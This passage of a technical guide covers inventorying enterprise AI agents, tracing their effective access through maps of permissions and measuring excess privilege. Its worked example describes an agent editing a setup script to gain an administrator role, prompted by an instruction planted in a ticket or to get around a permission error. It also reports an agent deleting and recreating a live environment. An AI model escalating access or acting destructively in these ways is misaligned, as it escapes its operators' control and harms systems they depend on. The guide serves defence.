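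**Tool-server configurations.** An agent that uses the Model Context Protocol usually has a file listing the tool servers it connects to and how to start them. Reading this file is often the quickest way to learn which tools an agent has. But the file may give only a server's address, and the server's own credential determines what its tools can do. The server's operator can also add tools without anyone editing the file.

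**Employees' machines.** Software for managing company laptops can list installed programs, browser extensions and running processes. It finds coding agents that run under an employee's own account, which directories miss. NIST's *Back to the Future* post says that such local agents make a central list hard to maintain. A scan will not cover personal laptops, and it may miss an agent that runs for ten minutes between scans.

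**Purchased software.** A supplier of personnel or sales software may add an agent to a product the company already uses. The agent may run entirely inside the supplier's systems, without adding an identity to the company's directory. Staff have to read the product's settings and release notes, then ask the supplier which agents are switched on, what data they can reach, whose permissions they use and how to turn them off. Staff will probably have to take some answers on trust, because the supplier holds the records of what its agent did.

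The same agent will appear in several places under different names. "Invoice Helper" in the list of consents may be "agent-invoice-01" in the directory. The inventory should keep every identifier that staff find, because later logs may use only one of them.

### What to record

In a February 2026 concept paper for NIST, Booth and colleagues seek public comment on which metadata is essential to an agent's identity, and whether that metadata should be fixed or change with each task. They also ask whether an identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. They do not answer these questions in the paper.

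A sensible inventory has fixed entries for an agent's configuration and leaves the details of each task, such as the user who asked and the token issued, to a log. The sample below is for the invoice agent. The last column matters because an owner's description of an agent's access is often wrong.

| Field | Sample entry | Where staff check it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Accounts manager; deputy, office manager | Both have accepted in writing |
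| Purpose | Enter supplier invoices in the payments spreadsheet | Owner |
| Identity | agent-invoice-01, version 4; nothing else uses it | Directory |
| Credentials and expiry | Access token, one hour; renewal token, ends 31 March 2027 | Login service |
| Tools | Search mail, read message, edit spreadsheet | Tool-server configuration |
| Permissions by resource | Invoices mailbox: read. Payments spreadsheet: read and write | Mail and spreadsheet services |
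| Whose authority it uses | Office manager's for mail; its own for the spreadsheet | List of consents |
| Who can stop it | Service desk, at any hour, by disabling the identity and ending its sessions | Trial on 24 November 2026 |
| Last review | 1 December 2026; next due 1 March 2027 | Review notes |

The record gives two expiry dates because an agent can often use a long-lived renewal token to obtain new short-lived access tokens. Listing only the access token's one-hour lifetime would make the access look far more temporary than it is. The record should identify each credential but never contain the secret itself, or the inventory will become a convenient target for thieves.

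"Permissions by resource" takes the most work because an entry such as "mail: read" could mean one mailbox or all of them, and only the mail service's settings show which. This part of the list covers only direct permissions. Tracing what the agent can reach through other accounts and programs is a separate task that starts from this list.

The steps recorded for stopping the agent need testing because disabling an account may not end an open session. In the sample, the service desk disabled the identity, ended its sessions and confirmed that the next tool call failed.

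NIST's project has progressed since February. Its concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a November conference session (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. According to Biometric Update's summary, NIST's ten tenets also call for agents' access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, which is a good reason to record when each agent's access expires and who can stop the agent. NIST plans a practice guide based on systems it will build in its laboratory from commercial products.

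Searching for "SI" as well as "AI" is useful for following the project, because NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" for "super intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to adopt the term, which covers the same systems as the legal definition of AI. Agencies do not have to revise older documents, and the concept paper still has "AI" in its title.

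Booth and colleagues exclude retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up documents and gives them to a model to help it answer a question, from the project's scope. An inventory should include these systems, because a company that left them out could miss an assistant that searches every employee's mail.

### What OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM contribute

Booth and colleagues list existing standards that the project might apply to agents. OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM can each supply part of an inventory record.

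OAuth provides evidence of delegated permission. In the sample record, the office manager's consent links the agent to a mailbox and a scope, and the login service can show when the manager consented. The scope may be too broad to fill in "permissions by resource", and the consent does not prove which software is using the token.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives a cryptographic identity to a *workload*, meaning a running program. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* explains how a workload gets this identity. The workload sends a checking service evidence about where and how it is running, which can include its code image and platform. The service verifies the evidence and issues a short-lived identity document, so developers need not store a long-lived secret in the program. An organisation can use the identity to connect a running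 copy to the configuration in its inventory, but the identity does not show which mailbox the program may read. If one program hosts all three configurations from the earlier example, they may share a single SPIFFE identity.

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is a standard way for one system to create, update and remove accounts in others. Booth and colleagues note that it provides neither authentication nor authorisation, but could be used to create and revoke agents' identities across systems. When the accounts department retires the invoice agent, a change in the directory could close the agent's accounts in other systems. This works only for applications that support SCIM, and an API key that somebody created by hand inside an application may still work afterwards.

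None of the three standards can establish why an agent exists or who should be responsible for it. Infosys, a consultancy, therefore puts registration before the SPIFFE check. A person approves a registry entry that lists the agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk level.

### What the vendors' registries hold

AWS released a preview of its Agent Registry in April 2026. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* describes a registry as a central catalogue, and a customer can keep one for the whole company or separate ones for each team, stage of development or type of resource. According to Techzine's *AWS launches Agent Registry for managing AI agents*, a record lists who published an agent or tool, which protocols it uses and how to call it. Staff can enter these details by hand or give the registry the address of an agent or tool server to collect them from. InfoQ (2026) reports that the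 registry can also include agents that run on other companies' clouds or on the customer's own machines.

Each record has an identifier, a version and a status. AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* lists nine statuses, including draft, pending approval, approved, rejected and deprecated. According to the launch announcement (AWS, 2026), administrators approve a record before other people can discover it in the catalogue, but this approval does not prove that anyone examined the agent's permissions. The audit trail described in the same announcement covers access to the registry and administrative changes to it, so an investigator needs other logs to find out what an agent did.

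Microsoft documents a registration record that holds an agent's display name, a description, the ID of the agent's Entra identity and the ID of the blueprint behind that identity. The record also includes an "agent card", a flexible document that can describe the agent's version, provider, capabilities, skills and security. The Entra identity's ID is probably the most useful field, because an administrator can use it to look up the agent's permissions in the directory. The card is only a description, so staff should check it against those permissions.

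Another Microsoft field, "createdBy", identifies the user or application that created the registration. That may be an installation program or an engineer who has since left, so the field does not reliably identify the owner.

These products make an inventory easier to keep by giving agents stable identifiers and putting the records where developers will look. But the inventory only includes agents that someone has registered, and a developer who pasted a key into a script last year has little reason to register the script now.

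### How inventories fail

Some agents never get listed because registering them takes time and brings questions. In a survey for the security vendor Zenity, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). A company can encourage registration by refusing to issue unregistered agents credentials for live systems, but employees could still lend an agent their own login.

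Other agents are left in place after their projects end. A developer may move to another team while the agent continues to run every night, or the agent may stop while its key still works. The NIST post warns that an agent may find such orphaned credentials and use them to gain more privileges. Staff should look for credentials that nobody has used for several months and identities whose owner has left. It is safer to disable these for a while before deleting them, in case one belongs to a job that runs once a year.

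Permissions inherited from an operator are harder to spot, because the agent's own record can look correct. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the incident, reported that an Amazon outage in December 2025 had involved Kiro, the company's coding agent (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval.

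Amazon disputes much of this. It attributed the interruption to user error, namely a misconfigured role, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was brief, without giving a duration, and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. It also said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

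Amazon afterwards added safeguards, including compulsory peer review for access to live systems, which The Decoder finds hard to reconcile with the company's explanation. But peer review is also an ordinary remedy for human error, so adding it does not show that the agent was to blame. For an inventory, what matters is that both accounts are compatible with the agent having worked with an engineer's access that was too broad. Amazon may be right that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage. The newspaper also reports that the agent selected the deletion itself.

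For an agent that borrows a user's access, the inventory should name the user's actual roles, and staff should review the entry whenever those roles change. An entry reading "Kiro: uses the engineer's permissions" would have been accurate but of little help, because somebody would still have had to look up the engineer's role and notice how much it allowed.

Even a careful inventory may be out of date when it is finished. Suppose a company with 100 agents adds five and retires three every week. A list that took six weeks to compile could omit about 30 live agents and include about 18 retired ones. Changes to the registries can cause similar problems. In a notice reproduced in Entra Diff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, Microsoft advises customers who use its older registry interface to plan to register their agents again once the replacement is available. Programs can refresh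 identities, expiry dates and permissions every day, but people need to confirm an agent's purpose and owner. Each field should therefore show when it was last checked.

### Estimating how many agents are missing

A team can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing two lists it compiled independently. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

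Suppose the directory and the exported consents together reveal 60 agents, which form the first list. A different team works from network logs, looking for programs that connect to model providers, and finds 45. After matching names and identifiers, the teams agree that 30 agents are on both lists. The first list therefore contains 30 of the 45 agents on the second, or two thirds. If it also contains two thirds of all the agents, the total is 90. As a formula:

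estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ agents on both = (60 × 45) ÷ 30 = 90

The two lists contain 75 different agents, so about 15 are missing and coverage is about 83%. Chance can shift this estimate a good deal because the numbers are small, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 77 to 102 agents in total.

That range allows for chance but not for lists that depend on each other. If registering an agent automatically creates its directory account, the registry and the directory will agree almost perfectly, however many agents are unregistered. The estimate can also be too low when some agents are easier to find than others. Suppose the IT department set up 50 agents and employees set up another 50 themselves. Two searches each find 40 of the IT department's agents, with 32 found by both, and 10 of the employees' agents, with two found by both. Combining the groups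 gives an estimate of (50 × 50) ÷ 34, or about 74 agents, when there are 100. Estimating each group separately gives 50 and 50, which is correct. But the estimate for the employees' agents depends on only two matches, and a third would have reduced it from 50 to about 33.

Errors can also make the estimate too high. If the teams overlook six of the 30 matches because the names differ, the estimate rises from 90 to about 113. The estimate also rises if one search could never have found some of the agents on the other list. For example, an agent inside purchased software usually connects to its model from the supplier's servers, so it will not appear in the customer's network logs. The teams should leave such agents out of the calculation and count them separately. Both lists must also use the same unit, or 40 running copies in the network logs will not match three configurations in the directory.

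A team can test its search more directly by asking a colleague to set up ten harmless agents, with no access to real data, in places where employees might put them. If the searchers find only six, they know which kinds of hiding place to examine next. Neither method covers agents that are beyond the reach of every search, such as one on an employee's personal laptop that uses a copied password. To find those, the company has to ask its staff, who are more likely to answer truthfully if they will not be punished for admitting to an unregistered agent.

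## Tracing what an agent can reach

An inventory lists what an agent may do directly. The agent can often do much more indirectly, because other programs act on what it writes, and some of them have powers it lacks. The agent that approves other people's access requests is a simple example. Finding such cases requires following the connections between accounts, which is slower than reading a list of permissions but not especially difficult.

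### Permissions and effective access

A program's effective access includes what it can get others to do, so it can exceed the program's own permissions. This gap existed before AI agents. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) drew much the same distinction for ordinary programs, using the words "permission" and "authority". Suppose Alice may read a file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob a copy whenever the file changes, Bob can learn everything in it, but an administrator who checks only Bob's permissions won't see that he can.

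Bob's effective access depends partly on what Alice does, which a list of permissions doesn't show. If Alice is an ordinary program, an engineer can read its code to find out what it passes on, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on whatever text it has read, so it is safer to assume that it might pass on anything it can open. Miller and Shapiro add that the principle of least privilege is ambiguous, because it could mean having as few permissions as possible or as little authority as possible. An agent with a single permission may still have far more authority than its task requires.

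### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also stored statistics on how people used the programming language in its own directory, so engineers gave it the right to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system checked the compiler's rights, which were sufficient, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

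The customer had no right to change that file, so a review of the customer's permissions would have found nothing wrong. A review of the compiler's permissions would have found a right it needed for its statistics. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it. It could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term security engineers still use.

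Hardy considered having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file's directory, but that directory had no name yet when the compiler was written, and some customers might have good reason to write there. The engineers then let programs choose between two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy prefers to use a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write there. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one.

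Miller and Shapiro use two Unix commands for copying a file to show the difference between giving a program a file's name and giving it the open file. With "cp", the user supplies two file names, so the program needs access to every file the user might name. With "cat" and a pair of redirection signs, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes the program only those. Developers can build agent tools the second way, so that a mail tool receives a reference to one mailbox instead of a mailbox name and a key to every mailbox.

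AI agents are likely to become confused deputies because they hold real credentials and take direction from text that many people can write. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses Hardy's term for an agent that misuses its valid credentials after an outsider tricks it. The instruction may also come from a colleague. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, warns that an agent may act under a different identity from the one that invoked it. For example, an intern who cannot open the customer database may be able to ask an agent whose account has access to it.

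Capabilities solve only part of this problem. If an agent holds references to two mailboxes, an instruction hidden in a message may still lead it to use the wrong one, because the model receives all its text together. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping two graphs, one showing how authority passes between parties and one showing where each piece of text came from. A tool call should be acceptable on both graphs. For example, an agent with the authority to send mail should not send it because a stranger's web page told it to.

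### One token, forty tools

A coding assistant can have too much access even without a confused deputy attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing its access. Parkinson and colleagues describe an assistant that connects to GitHub with a classic personal access token, a long-lived credential that a user creates for programs. The token's "repo" scope gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the assistant needs only two of those tools, both read-only, and only in that repository. Parkinson and colleagues link this kind of surplus access to a reported leak of private repositories.

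GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, and one that can only read a single repository would be enough for the summary. But the user might next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and then ask for something in another repository. A user who has to issue a new token each time will be tempted to go back to the broad one.

For a user with 50 repositories, the assistant's 40 tools make about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, but the task needs only two. This count may understate the assistant's effective access. One of its tools can edit a build script, and if the company's deployment pipeline runs that script with credentials for the live servers, the assistant can reach those servers too, even though no GitHub permission lists them.

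### Drawing the map

An investigator can find such routes by drawing a map of the systems around the agent:

1. Draw a point for each identity, role, credential, tool and resource in the agent's inventory record.
2. Draw an arrow from one point to another wherever one can control, write to or approve the other, and write the reason beside it. Add new points as they come up.
3. Start at the agent and follow every arrow to the next point, then every arrow from there, until no new points appear. Label each point with the smallest number of steps it takes to get there.
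4. Check the points reached against the organisation's definition of privileged access.

People most often leave out arrows that start at a resource. If a program reads a file and does what the file specifies, anyone who can write to the file can direct the program, so an arrow should run from the file to the program. Stored credentials should also be on the map. If an agent can open a settings file that contains a key, one arrow should run from the agent to the key and another from the key to the identity it unlocks.

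Some arrows are also less certain than others. A scheduled job will run whatever its script contains, but an agent that reads a message may or may not act on it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) distinguishes which agents can deliver messages to whom, which can authorise an action, and which can request it. Being able to send a message doesn't give an agent the power to approve an action or access to a tool. A team can still keep everything on one map by drawing solid lines for control and dotted lines for messages that an agent might act on. Where a step needs a second person's approval, the arrow's label should include that condition.

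### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its IT setup guides up to date. The guide agent reads support tickets to see what confuses people, comments on the tickets, and edits a shared folder that holds the guides and some setup scripts. It has no administrator role. The map has eight points: the guide agent, the shared folder, the ticket queue, a helpdesk agent, the employees' accounts, a service account that runs jobs at night, the directory administrator role and the payroll. An outside supplier runs the payroll with its own logins.

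| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Guide agent | Shared folder | The agent can edit the files |
| Guide agent | Ticket queue | The agent can add comments |
| Shared folder | Night account | A scheduled job runs the scripts under this account |
| Night account | Administrator role | The account can assign the role to any identity |
| Ticket queue | Helpdesk agent | The agent reads tickets and acts on them (dotted) |
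| Ticket queue | Guide agent | The agent reads tickets (dotted) |
| Helpdesk agent | Employees' accounts | The agent can reset passwords |
| Employees' accounts | Shared folder | IT staff can edit the files |

The guide agent can reach the shared folder and the ticket queue in one step, the night account and the helpdesk agent in two, and the administrator role and the employees' accounts in three. No arrow leads to the payroll.

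The guide agent would edit a setup script to get the administrator role. That night the scheduled job would run the script under the night account, and the script would assign the role to the agent's identity. None of these steps would need approval. The agent might do this because someone planted an instruction in a ticket, or to get around a permission error.

Every setting on this route has an innocent explanation. The guides and scripts have always shared a folder, the job has to run under some account, and an administrator who has since left may have given that account its power so that it could set up new staff. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* observes that routes through agents tend to arise this way, from several valid configurations that often belong to different teams. Each team can therefore review its own settings carefully and still miss the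 route.

Stopping the guide agent from editing scripts is worth doing, but it leaves a longer route open. The agent could post a misleading comment on a ticket, which might cause the helpdesk agent to reset the password of someone in IT whose account can edit the scripts. This route takes six steps and depends on the helpdesk agent making a mistake. Removing the night account's right to assign roles closes both routes and probably inconveniences fewer people. After any change, the team should redraw the map and trace it again.

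The arrows on the map are also worth testing. An engineer could put a harmless script in the folder that writes the name of its account to a log, then check the log the next morning. If nothing appears, the job may no longer be running, and the arrow should come off the map.

### Tracing backwards from the role

A company with hundreds of agents may prefer to start at the administrator role and follow the arrows backwards. In the example, this leads first to the night account, then to the shared folder, then to the guide agent and the employees' accounts, and then to the ticket queue and the helpdesk agent. Anyone who can write a ticket therefore has a route to the administrator role, including a temporary worker who can do nothing else. A trace forward from the guide agent would not have shown who could influence that agent.

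BloodHound Enterprise, SpecterOps's route-mapping product, starts with Tier Zero, the accounts and machines that control everyone's identity, and anything a customer has added to that list. It then adds the members of every listed group and the holders of every listed role, followed by the containers and policies that control those members. It treats any other route into the resulting set as a finding.

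Software that traces what an agent can reach has to follow each platform's rules, or it will show access that the agent does not have. In Active Directory, a group can contain another group, and the inner group's members get the outer group's permissions. Azure does not pass permissions on this way, so BloodHound counts only direct members there.

SpecterOps has a preview extension that adds Microsoft's agent identities to the same map, along with relationships from Copilot Studio and Power Automate, which staff can use to build agents and automated workflows. Such software makes it practical to repeat the trace every day. However, it can follow only the connections it collects, so someone may need to add a point to the map by hand for a key that a developer pasted into a script.

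### What theory rules out

Following arrows on a fixed map always ends, because the map has a finite number of points. Working out what an agent could *ever* reach is much harder, because access changes as administrators grant roles and programs create accounts. An agent may be able to do both.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question with a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a person or a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists the subject's rights over the object. A system has a fixed set of commands for changing the matrix. If the rights a command requires are present, it adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give anyone else the right to read it.

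They then asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could add a particular right to a cell that lacked it. They proved that no procedure can answer this correctly for every access system.

The proof uses a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access system that imitates any such machine. Each subject stands for one cell of the tape, and the rights it holds over itself record the symbol written there. Another right marks the machine's position on the tape and its current state. Each command carries out one move, and creating a subject adds a cell to the tape. A certain right appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. Mathematicians already knew that no general procedure can predict whether a Turing machine will reach that state, so none can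 predict whether the right will appear.

An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a particular agent can get the right to change a particular database. Tripunitara and Li (2006) proved in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that this narrower problem has no general solution either. They also found errors in the 1976 paper, though none affected its main theorem. One error was in a secondary proof that textbooks had reproduced, and they corrected the proof without changing its result.

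The difficulty of this analysis depends largely on whether commands can create new subjects and objects. Without creation, a procedure always exists, although Harrison and colleagues showed that in the worst case the work probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. Agents that can create accounts or start other agents with their own credentials can therefore make access harder to analyse. An organisation will find the analysis easier if it lets only a few closely watched identities do this.

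### Simpler rules that a program can check

The theorem covers all possible access systems together and does not prevent anyone from analysing a particular one. Harrison and colleagues expected readers to misunderstand this, and wrote that the result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would only have to work on restricted or individual cases. Miller and Shapiro still complained in 2003 that people often took the paper to mean that the question is never decidable, when at least three protection systems had been shown to be decidably safe. In 2005, Li and Tripunitara's *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control* called a similar belief a myth and gave an efficient procedure for answering the question in one well-known scheme where owners decide who may use their files.

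The best-known restricted model is *take-grant*, in which the map of points and arrows changes by only four rules. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets them out:

- **Take:** if an agent has the "take" right over an account, it can acquire any right that the account holds.
- **Grant:** if an agent has the "grant" right over an account, it can give that account any right that the agent holds.
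- **Create:** an agent can create a new point and have rights over it.
- **Remove:** an agent can give up rights that it holds.

Under these rules, a program can determine whether an identity could ever acquire a given right, in time proportional to the number of points and arrows in the map. The rules allow unlimited creation, as the general model does, so unlimited creation alone does not make the question unanswerable. The tradeoff is that the rules are crude. They cannot express a policy that lets an agent pass on the right to read a file but not the right to change it, so take-grant does not describe most commercial systems accurately.

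Snyder also considered theft, in which someone acquires a right that none of its original holders handed over, and worked out the smallest number of subjects that must take part. An auditor could use this number to rank the routes on a map. On the three-step route in the example, only the guide agent has to do anything unusual, because the scheduled job does the rest. The six-step route also needs the helpdesk agent. Routes that need only one agent to go wrong generally deserve attention first, even when they are longer.

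### What an auditor can conclude

Despite the 1976 theorem, an auditor can say whether a route exists on today's map. The theorem does give reason to doubt a vendor that promises to prove, for any customer's systems, that an agent can never become an administrator. It is reasonable to ask the vendor which rules for changing permissions the proof assumes, and whether the customer's systems follow them.

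Auditors can also assess what an agent might reach in the future by assuming the worst. They can treat an identity that can assign roles as already holding every role it could assign, and assume that an agent will obey any message it can read. Miller and Shapiro explain that this kind of cautious analysis gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". In the example, the administrator role is a "maybe" because the guide agent might never touch the scripts.

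The "no" for the payroll is reliable only if the map is complete. Suppose the payroll supplier emails a login link to any user who forgets a password. Anyone who controls a payroll clerk's account can then request a link, open it and log in. The map therefore needs an arrow from the employees' accounts to the payroll, which puts the payroll four steps from the guide agent. This route existed all along, but the map omitted it because nobody had thought to ask about the email.

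In practice, a missing arrow causes wrong answers much more often than undecidability does. Parkinson and colleagues explain why even a central service that issues all of an agent's credentials cannot fully measure the agent's effective access. Tools may have their own credentials, tool servers may keep tokens after a task ends, and a confused deputy may let the agent use authority that the service never issued. An auditor's report should therefore list the systems that the map covers and the date of the data, so that readers can judge how far to trust a "no" answer.

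### Least autonomy

A map of several hundred agents will contain more routes than anyone can review, so a team needs a way to choose among them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes one, and argues that least privilege is not enough for agents, for two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access, which Parisel calls *gatekeeping*. An agent's reach may also include the permissions of other agents it can influence, which Parisel calls *composition*.

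The model starts by arranging everything the company owns in a tree. The whole company is at the top, at depth 0, with divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and so on down to single resources. The distance between two resources depends on the smallest part of the company that contains both:

distance = sensitivity multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of that smallest shared part. If two resources have only the whole company in common, D is 0 and the second factor is 1/2. If they belong to the same division but different departments, D is 1 and the factor is 1/8. The multiplier depends on the more sensitive of the two resources and ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Each level of the tree changes the result by a factor of four, which is more than the multiplier can offset.

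Parisel works through an imaginary company in which the resources that matter most have a multiplier of 1.75.

| Smallest shared part | D | Factor | Distance | Example pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 0 | 1/2 | 0.875 | A legal audit package and a software build record |
| Operations division | 1 | 1/8 | 0.21875 | Wire transfers and a software release list |
| Finance department | 2 | 1/32 | about 0.055 | Wire transfers and a finance approval queue |
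| Finance controls team | 3 | 1/128 | about 0.014 | A decision queue and the release it controls |

Two agents "meet" in this model if one can write something that the other can read, or if they can message each other directly. Messaging counts in both directions because an agent that only receives tasks can influence the sender through the results it returns. When two agents meet through a shared resource, the model uses the greatest distance between anything one can write and anything the other can read. If that distance is at or above a chosen threshold, an arrow of influence runs from the writer to the reader. An agent's *effective autonomy* includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

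In one of Parisel's cases, an agent in finance writes market-risk reports and puts evidence in a review queue. Another agent reads the queue and decides whether the finance agent may access a restricted release. The deciding agent can also read the engineering department's deployment policy, which is 0.21875 away from the market-risk report. That distance equals the example's threshold, so the model draws an arrow from the finance agent to the deciding agent. It then flags the pair, because the finance agent can influence the decision about its own access. Neither agent's permissions are alarming, and a reviewer who checked one agent at a time would probably approve both.

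This is an advantage over a list of permissions. The model can also run on a large company's data. With 100 agents and 50 permitted actions each, a program compares at most about 25 million pairs of actions, which takes an ordinary computer very little time.

The results depend heavily on the threshold, though, and Parisel says that choosing it is a matter of policy. The example contains five meetings between agents. At a threshold of 0.21875, four of them produce arrows, and the model flags two pairs for dangerous combinations of influence and approval. At 0.25, only one arrow remains and the model flags neither pair, although every permission is the same. A company that reports fewer dangerous combinations than last year may just have raised its threshold, so the threshold should appear beside the result.

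The shape of the tree affects the distance just as much. In Parisel's company, the legal department belongs to a different division from engineering. If a reorganisation moved it into the same division, the distance between the legal audit package and the build record would fall from 0.875 to 0.21875, even though each agent could open the same files as before.

Distance is also a doubtful measure of danger. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource, which Parisel lists among the model's limitations. Two resources in the same department can never be more than 0.0625 apart, even with the highest multiplier. If the company with the guide agent keeps its tickets, scripts and directory in one IT department, the model would draw no arrow between the guide agent and the night account at Parisel's threshold. It would miss the three-step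 route to the administrator role, which a plain trace finds because it follows every arrow regardless of distance. It is safest to use the model to decide which traced routes to examine first, and to treat any route to privileged access as urgent whatever its distance.

Parisel has so far shown the model working only on an invented company, and leaves its accuracy on real ones to future research. Even an accurate arrow would mean only that one agent could influence another. To find out whether the finance agent has ever swayed a decision about its own access, an investigator would have to read what it wrote in the review queue and check what the deciding agent did next.

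## Measuring how much access is held and how much is excess

A map shows where an agent's access leads. A manager with hundreds of agents also needs figures to decide which agents to deal with first and to tell whether their access is shrinking. There are several ways to produce these figures, and they can give different results for the same agent.

### Five measures of one agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to maintain its internal reports. The agent holds 40 permissions: 24 to read, 12 to write (change) and 4 to administer, which means changing a resource's settings or deciding who may use it. Over 90 days the agent used 10 of the read permissions, 2 of the write permissions and none of the administer permissions. Some measures also need a weight for each class of permission. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

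| Measure | Formula | Result for the reports agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of permissions | reads + writes + administer permissions | 24 + 12 + 4 = 40 |
| Share used in a period | permissions used ÷ permissions held | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% |
| Permissions weighted by power | sum of (number × weight) | 24×1 + 12×3 + 4×9 = 96 units |
| Access multiplied by time | sum of (weight × hours held) | 96 × 24 = 2,304 unit-hours a day |
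| Excess over one task | total weight of permissions held but not needed | 96 − 5 = 91 units |

The last row assumes a task that needs two reads and one write, such as correcting a figure in a report. The share used can also be weighted. The ten reads and two writes come to 16 units out of 96, or 17%, compared with 30% in an unweighted count.

The number of permissions an agent holds is the easiest figure to get, but it depends on what the platform calls a permission. GitHub's "repo" scope would count as one permission, even though it covers about 40 tools.

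Calculating the share used requires logs as well as a list of permissions. If a service doesn't log reads, read permissions will look unused when they aren't. A 90-day period will also miss a job that runs once a year. The figure can also improve for a bad reason. If a vague instruction led the reports agent to open the other 14 things it is allowed to read, its share used would rise from 30% to 65%.

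### How the weights change the ranking

If the company removes the four administer permissions, the count falls by 10%, from 40 to 36, and the weighted total falls by 37.5%, from 96 to 60. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the same change would reduce the weighted total by only 20%, from 60 to 48.

Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent holds only 80 read permissions, so it scores 80 units under either set of weights. The reports agent ranks above it with weights of 1, 3 and 9, at 96 units, but below it with weights of 1, 2 and 3, at 60. Which ranking is right depends on a judgement about how many read permissions are as worrying as one administer permission.

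Researchers make that judgement in different ways. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) weights unneeded tool calls at 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone could undo the effect and how far it reaches. On this scale, one irreversible payment to a stranger counts as much as 27 harmless reads.

The safest approach is to publish the number of permissions in each class, so that readers can apply their own weights. Anyone who uses a weighted total should choose the weights before seeing the results, as Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *CreepScope*, and check whether different weights change the ranking.

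### What clouds and GitHub workflows have shown

The best-known figures on unused access come from cloud accounts and predate most companies' use of AI agents. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of the permissions they held. Microsoft reported in a new edition, announced in March 2023, that identities used 1% of their permissions (Simons, 2023). Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) covered 209 million identities and 51,000 permissions. Of those permissions, 2% were used and half were high-risk.

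These figures do not show that use doubled between the last two reports. The 2021 figure is a share of identities, while the later ones are shares of permissions. The 51,000 permissions in the 2024 report must be different kinds of permission, since there are far fewer of them than identities. It is unclear whether the 1% figure was calculated the same way. The 2024 data also came from customers of a Microsoft permissions-management product, who may not be typical.

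Another older measurement covers GitHub workflows, which are series of steps that the service runs automatically, for instance to test new code. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 workflows were over-privileged. This is a yes-or-no measure, so a workflow with one surplus permission counts the same as one with twenty.

Before companies had many agents, ordinary programs normally had more access than they needed. Agents that reuse those programs' accounts will inherit the excess, but the percentages from that period are a poor estimate of how much access agents hold today.

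### Multiplying access by time

Suppose the reports agent works for one hour a day. Removing the permissions it didn't use in 90 days would cut its exposure from 2,304 unit-hours a day to 384. Granting the remaining 16 units only during the working hour would cut it further, to 16 unit-hours. The time limit makes the larger proportional difference, but it wouldn't change a count of permissions.

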